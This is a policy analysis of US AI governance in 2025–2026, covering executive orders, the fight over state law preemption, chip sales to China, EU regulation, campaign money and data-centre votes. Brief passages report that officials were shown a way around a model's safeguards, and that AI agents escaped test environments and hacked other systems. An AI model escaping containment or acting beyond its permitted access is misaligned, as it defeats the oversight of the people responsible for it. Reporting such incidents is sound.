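Presidents have to justify their decisions in public more often than companies do. An American executive order usually opens with a section on its purpose, so readers can see which belief a president used to defend a policy, even if the real motive was different. Since January 2025, Trump's administration has justified most of its AI policy by saying that the United States is in a race with other nations. It presents prosperity as the reward for winning and freedom from constraint as the way to win.

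| Date | Measure | Claim used to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| January 20–23, 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's AI order and signs his own | Race, freedom |
| February 11, 2025 | Vance speaks in Paris | Prosperity, freedom, race |
| July 23, 2025 | AI Action Plan | Race, with prosperity as the reward |
| July 23, 2025 | Faster federal permits for data centres | Race |
| December 11, 2025 | Order against state AI laws | Race, as the reason for freedom |
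| June 2, 2026 | Voluntary government testing of frontier models | National security |
| June 12, 2026 | Restriction of two Anthropic models | National security |

The inevitability claim is almost absent from these measures. Officials who want their country to hurry have to treat the race as undecided, and few politicians would want to tell voters that machines are bound to surpass them.

### From Biden's order to the Action Plan

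In October 2023 Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked that order on the day he returned to office, according to US Code notes reproduced by Counsel Stack. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered that policy. He also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

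The revocation probably did little to speed up AI, because Biden's order had not limited what companies could build and its reporting rule applied to only a handful of the largest training runs. The revocation mattered more as a signal of what the new government would tolerate.

Vance gave the fullest official statement of the accelerationist case in Paris that February. In Roll Call's transcript, *Remarks* (2025), he warns that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" and that restrictions would unfairly benefit incumbents. The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying that the future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". But he also promised that AI "will never replace human beings". Altman and the founders of Mechanize expect that it will, and the forecasts of explosive growth depend on that replacement.

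Vance credited America's open regulatory environment for its lead, and cited an estimate that the world would spend about $700 billion on AI in 2028. By October 2026, four American companies planned to invest more than that in a single year, though not all of it in AI. Accelerationists can cite these plans as evidence of what freedom achieves, but the plans also show that California's safety law, which took effect that January, had not driven investors away.

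The government published *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) on July 23, 2025. It contains more than 90 federal actions, according to a White House press release (2025). Trump's foreword calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", but the plan is less hostile to safety work than that language suggests. It also calls for government testing of frontier models for national security risks, and for research into how models work and how to control them. The plan evidently rests on the view that a country can race and test at the same time, which Andreessen's manifesto hardly allows.

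Trump signed an order on data centres the same day. It offers federal land and quicker environmental reviews to projects such as data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. It replaced an order on AI infrastructure that Biden had signed in his last week in office. Both presidents wanted to build quickly to keep the country competitive, but Biden had attached conditions on clean energy. Federal permits are only part of what a developer needs. Most data centres stand on private land, where local officials decide on zoning and a utility has to connect the site to the grid.

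Sacks signed the plan together with Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. That December, the order against state laws gave the holder of his post a role in six of its nine sections. Sacks had left the job by May 2026, but he could still change policy with a phone call.

### The attempt to override state laws

Federal preemption means that a national law or order overrides state laws, in this case on AI. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders tried again that autumn, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, but that attempt also failed.

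Trump then acted without Congress. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the race between nations to justify freedom from constraint more explicitly than any other official text. In it, Trump argues that America is in a race for supremacy and that to win it, companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He ordered the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The commerce secretary was to list the most onerous state laws, and states with laws on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money. Trump exempted child safety, data-centre infrastructure and the states' own use of AI from the national law he wanted Congress to pass.

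His main practical complaint is that 50 states will produce 50 sets of rules. This is a serious problem when the rules conflict, but much less so when they differ only in strictness. New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. A company that reports within 72 hours obeys both. If state *i* demands a level of care sᵢ on the same scale, a company that operates everywhere needs to reach only the highest level,

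max(s₁, s₂, …, s₅₀),

and not the sum of all 50. The paperwork may still differ, and one strict state can in effect set the rule for the whole country, which voters elsewhere may reasonably resent.

The argument from the race between nations is weaker. If state laws took up 1% of a frontier developer's research time, they would set the company back by less than four days a year, while the American lead is between two and eight months. Accelerationists would need evidence of a far larger burden to show that state laws endanger that lead.

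The president also cannot cancel a state law by himself. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has made this objection to each of the administration's moves. The administration can ask judges to strike a law down for burdening trade between states, but the Supreme Court made such challenges harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law on pork that mostly affected farmers in other states. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission tried another route by proposing a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict.

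A lawsuit can help weaken a law even if no court rules on it. In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with a milder one based on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits were probably not the only cause, because Colorado's governor had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it.

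Debate in Congress has shifted from whether to override state AI laws to which ones to override. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill in June 2026 that would have overridden certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to Broadband Breakfast, Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

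On November 19, after the midterm elections, Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead. It would set a national minimum but let states keep stricter rules, so companies would not get the single rule they wanted. If Congress required companies to report incidents within seven days, that deadline would replace California's 15 days but not New York's 72 hours, whereas ordinary preemption would replace both.

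### What the states require

California, New York and Illinois have the state laws that most directly concern frontier models. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the payments news site The Paypers, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describe the laws' main terms.

| State | In force | Main duties of large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
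| New York (RAISE Act) | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

None of the three laws limits how capable a model may become or makes a company wait for approval before releasing it, so accelerationists exaggerate when they call these laws a brake on AI. The complaint that such laws crush start-ups doesn't apply to New York's, which covers only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Its largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The legislature originally voted for $10 million. A $1 million fine is unlikely to deter a company with a strong reason to hide an incident.

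### Chips for China

People who make the race claim on strategic grounds want to deny China advanced chips, while those who make it on commercial grounds want to sell China the chips so that it comes to depend on them. Trump's administration has both blocked and allowed sales of advanced chips to China.

| Date | Decision | Belief it fits |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden bars sales of the most advanced AI chips to China | Deny China the chips |
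| April 2025 | Trump's government requires a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within Biden's limits | Deny China the chips |
| July–August 2025 | It agrees to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue | Make China depend on them |
| December 2025 | Trump agrees to sales of the much stronger H200 in return for 25% | Make China depend on them |

In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the change by saying that America should sell enough chips to get Chinese developers "addicted" to its technology. This resembles Huang's argument about a rival Chinese platform. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared the H200 decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic has continued to call for a longer American lead.

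Huang and Amodei disagree partly about how many Chinese chips each American chip replaces. An H200 has about as much raw computing power as the older H100, and one estimate puts China's total at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s. If Nvidia sold China 500,000 H200s and Huawei's output stayed the same, China would have 18% more computing power. If every sale replaced an equally powerful Huawei chip, China would gain nothing. In the next year or two the first case is much closer to the truth, because Huawei is already making as many chips as its factories and memory supply allow. Over ten years Huang may have a point, since Nvidia's sales would leave Huawei with less money to improve its products. Which effect matters more depends on when superintelligence arrives, so people who expect it soon should side with Amodei.

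The plan to create dependence also needs China's cooperation. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 almost as soon as America allowed it, presumably because they had heard what Lutnick said. Hyams cites an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, a research organisation, whose title calls the American policy on chip sales "strategically incoherent and unenforceable". "Incoherent" is fair if the administration has one goal, but the policy may be a compromise between officials with different goals, with a payment to the Treasury added. A quarter of the $50 billion that Huang estimated the Chinese market was worth would bring the Treasury $12.5 billion a year.

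In December 2025 Trump kept Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips out of the deal. The controls still had some effect in November 2026, when *The Business Times* reported that American chip curbs threatened Chinese model development.

### The review order and the restriction of June 2026

Until the spring of 2026, accelerationists could be largely satisfied with the administration's domestic policy. Then the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials, and Trump planned to sign an order on May 21 about government testing of such models. eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* reports that the order would have given officials 90 days to review a new model before release, and that Sacks warned the president hours before the ceremony that it would slow innovation. Other technology leaders also called, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back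 Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. Trump cancelled the event, saying he did not want to endanger the country's lead. San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* quotes him: "We're leading China, we're leading everybody."

Trump signed an order on June 2 after all. Under it, developers of the most capable models can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using secret tests of their hacking ability. The order rules out any mandatory licence, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) still called it a "marked change" from Trump's largely hands-off approach.

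It is unclear how much the phone calls achieved. Most reports describe the June version as weaker, but Lawfare notes that it is nearly identical to a draft that *Politico* published on May 22, the day after the cancelled ceremony. If that draft was the one Trump refused to sign, the lobbying delayed the order by 12 days and changed little else. Either way, a 30-day review would delay only a model's release. The developer could keep using the model to build the next one, so the review would hardly affect the race that Aschenbrenner describes.

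Ten days later, on June 12, the government took the much harsher step of ordering Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The export control directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not comply without switching the models off for everyone, so it did.

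The directive gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that someone had shown officials how to get around Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. The company said the method had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, nobody could release a new frontier model. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that the warning came from researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider.

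The government lifted the ban on Fable 5 on June 30, after 18 days. It allowed Mythos 5 back only for selected American organisations. By then OpenAI had also limited its GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers, at the administration's request.

Combs (2026), in *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?*, raised the suspicion that the government was punishing Anthropic, which had quarrelled with the Pentagon in February. The government gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI only a request, which supports the suspicion. But it restricted both companies, and officials had been worried about Mythos for months. Without the government's internal records, nobody outside can tell whether it would have treated another company's model the same way.

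An administration that opposed "cumbersome" rules had withdrawn a commercial product worldwide overnight, without publishing a standard that the company could have met. This was a tighter constraint than anything in the laws of California, New York or Illinois. Officials treated AI as a strategic weapon, and governments rarely leave such weapons to the market. The race between nations can therefore lead to more constraint, although accelerationists often assume that it supports less. A company that wants predictable rules has reason to prefer a statute to a sudden order by letter. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair process set out in law.

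### Trump's statements in the autumn

In September, Amodei, Altman and Musk called for slower AI development, and Trump refused. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland on September 13, according to *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force* (Stanciuc, 2026). He complained of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". The Associated Press reported the next day that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax".

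Trump's tone then softened. After Xi visited the White House later that month, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave America far behind China, according to Reuters. He met Xi again that month in Shenzhen and said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). No written statement from the talks included that agreement.

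Trump's position has changed less than it seems. He began to talk about dangers that both countries share, but he had already said in Ireland that "we can put guardrails", while dismissing the people asking for them. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. By early December he had not asked Congress to limit what AI companies may build.

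Accelerationists who invoke the race assume that China will not hold back, no matter what America does. A president who negotiates joint guardrails is at least testing that assumption, but the test will mean little until the two governments agree on something each can verify.

### How China and Europe use the race claim

China's officials and state media present the race as an American obsession. In *美发布新版人工智能行政令* ("The US issues a new AI executive order"), published in a Chinese military newspaper in June, Wang Daning (2026) argued that Trump's review order served "America First" and American AI hegemony. Wang thought that letting the government choose "trusted partners" would create a small club whose members had to accept American standards. China had earlier promoted open-source AI at the Paris summit as a way to spread the benefits around the world, according to Dayton Daily News' *JD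 Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025).

The Chinese government still protects its lead where it has one. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, with easier treatment for open-source releases (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*). Although it wants to lead in AI, it rejects the claim that developers should be free from constraint. Hyams notes that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, argued in September that AI threatened party rule and called for more control.

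European leaders accept part of the race claim but reject the conclusion Vance drew from it. At the Paris summit, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, said the AI race was "far from being over" and announced a plan to raise €200 billion for investment. But the European Union kept its AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters reported that the Commission planned to open investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, after both companies disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

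The fear of falling behind has had some effect in Brussels too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit. Critics saw the proposal as giving in to American pressure, though many European companies had also asked for a delay.

### The money in the midterm elections

Accelerationists also tried to influence who was elected to write laws. In August 2025 a group of investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. It began with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, and the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway. One arm supports Democrats and another supports Republicans.

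The network copied Fairshake, a committee funded by the cryptocurrency industry that had spent more than $100 million on the 2024 elections. Its first named target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Such a campaign can influence other legislators as well as the district's voters, because those legislators see what happened to the sponsor of an AI law.

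Irwin and colleagues describe another group, Innovation Council Action, whose directors include executives of Sacks's investment firm and a consultant said to oversee Vance's relations with donors. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, set up by two former members of Congress, one from each party, to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. Hyams's Guardrails Alliance is another committee on that side. The election was therefore partly a contest between AI companies, with OpenAI's president and Anthropic funding opposing sides.

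Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on November 3. A wave election is a poor test of whether the accelerationists' money was wasted. When voters turn against the party in power, its candidates lose for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, and a network that backs both parties will see some of its candidates win and others lose because of the wave alone.

If a committee's advertising adds one percentage point to a candidate's vote share, and results vary between districts by about five points for other reasons, the uncertainty in the average effect across *n* races is about 5/√*n* points. Researchers would need 100 races for the effect to be twice the uncertainty. The committee would also have to choose those races at random, but real committees give to likely winners, whom they want as friends, and to candidates in close races. Opposing groups also spend in some of the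 same districts, and industry-funded political advertisements often don't mention the industry.

In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising change almost nobody's choice of candidate in a general election. They found larger effects in some primaries, where voters know less about the candidates and cannot rely on party labels.

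The threat of campaign spending can also frighten legislators before anyone votes, though the evidence for this is mixed. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after the campaign against Bores had begun, but only once the legislature had agreed to weaken it. Illinois passed a stricter law the following summer. The threat did not stop either state from passing a law, but it may have discouraged legislators in other states from introducing bills.

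### Data-centre votes and public opinion

The local votes on data centres show voters' views more clearly, because voters answered one question at a time. Irwin and colleagues report that 40 of 41 jurisdictions in ten states voted against unchecked construction. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents talked mostly about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

The votes bear directly on the accelerationists' claim about prosperity. A town near a data centre may get noise and higher electricity bills, while most of the income goes to shareholders and customers elsewhere. Andreessen's argument that nearly everyone gains from technology in the long run is little help to a household whose electricity bill has just risen. The votes could also slow AI more than any safety law now in force, because companies cannot train larger models without data centres to house the chips.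 However, the votes were not about superintelligence, and the 41 places were not a random sample, since a measure usually reaches the ballot where opponents are already organised.

Wang cites surveys in which about 70% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 51% were pessimistic about its long-term effects. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. About 10% wanted AI developed as fast as possible with fewer rules, which is close to the accelerationist position.

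People give up nothing by giving such answers, and few voters seem to have chosen a candidate because of AI. Irwin and colleagues think AI mattered indirectly, through worries about the economy, corruption and a government that serves the wealthy. Accelerationists can also reply that a majority may be wrong about a technology, as many people were about nuclear power. But they need permits, electricity and friendly legislators, so public opposition is a practical problem for them even if their case for speed is correct.

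### What the new Congress may change

Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, report that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the vote. They think the new Congress could bring a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties with Europe, but that it will not end the patchwork of state laws.

Trump can still veto any bill until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, and most bills need the support of 60 of the 100 senators to reach a vote. A ban on superintelligence like the one Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September is therefore very unlikely to become law before then. Congress can investigate without the president's approval, and Irwin and colleagues expect Democrats to examine the White House's relations with AI companies and the companies' responses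 to the recent hacking incidents. Committees could demand internal documents about the ban on Anthropic's models and about executives' private views on China.

Democrats also disagree among themselves. "There is no plan," one party insider told Irwin. "It's just various tribes warring in the dark." Some want a moratorium on data centres and taxes to protect workers, while others would settle for agreements that compensate local communities. A cautious group would start by making California's and New York's disclosure rules national law. Another follows the AI safety groups, which want independent audits and tighter limits on chip exports.

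The most plausible law would override state laws with the single national rule AI companies want, in exchange for real duties on those companies, which Democrats can now insist on. The accelerationists probably had their best chance of a weak national standard that overrode the states in 2025, when Republicans controlled both chambers, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the proposed ban on state AI laws. Trahan's floor would give companies much less than they could have had in a compromise then. Trump may prefer no law at all, in which case the states will keep writing the rules while the Justice Department sues them.
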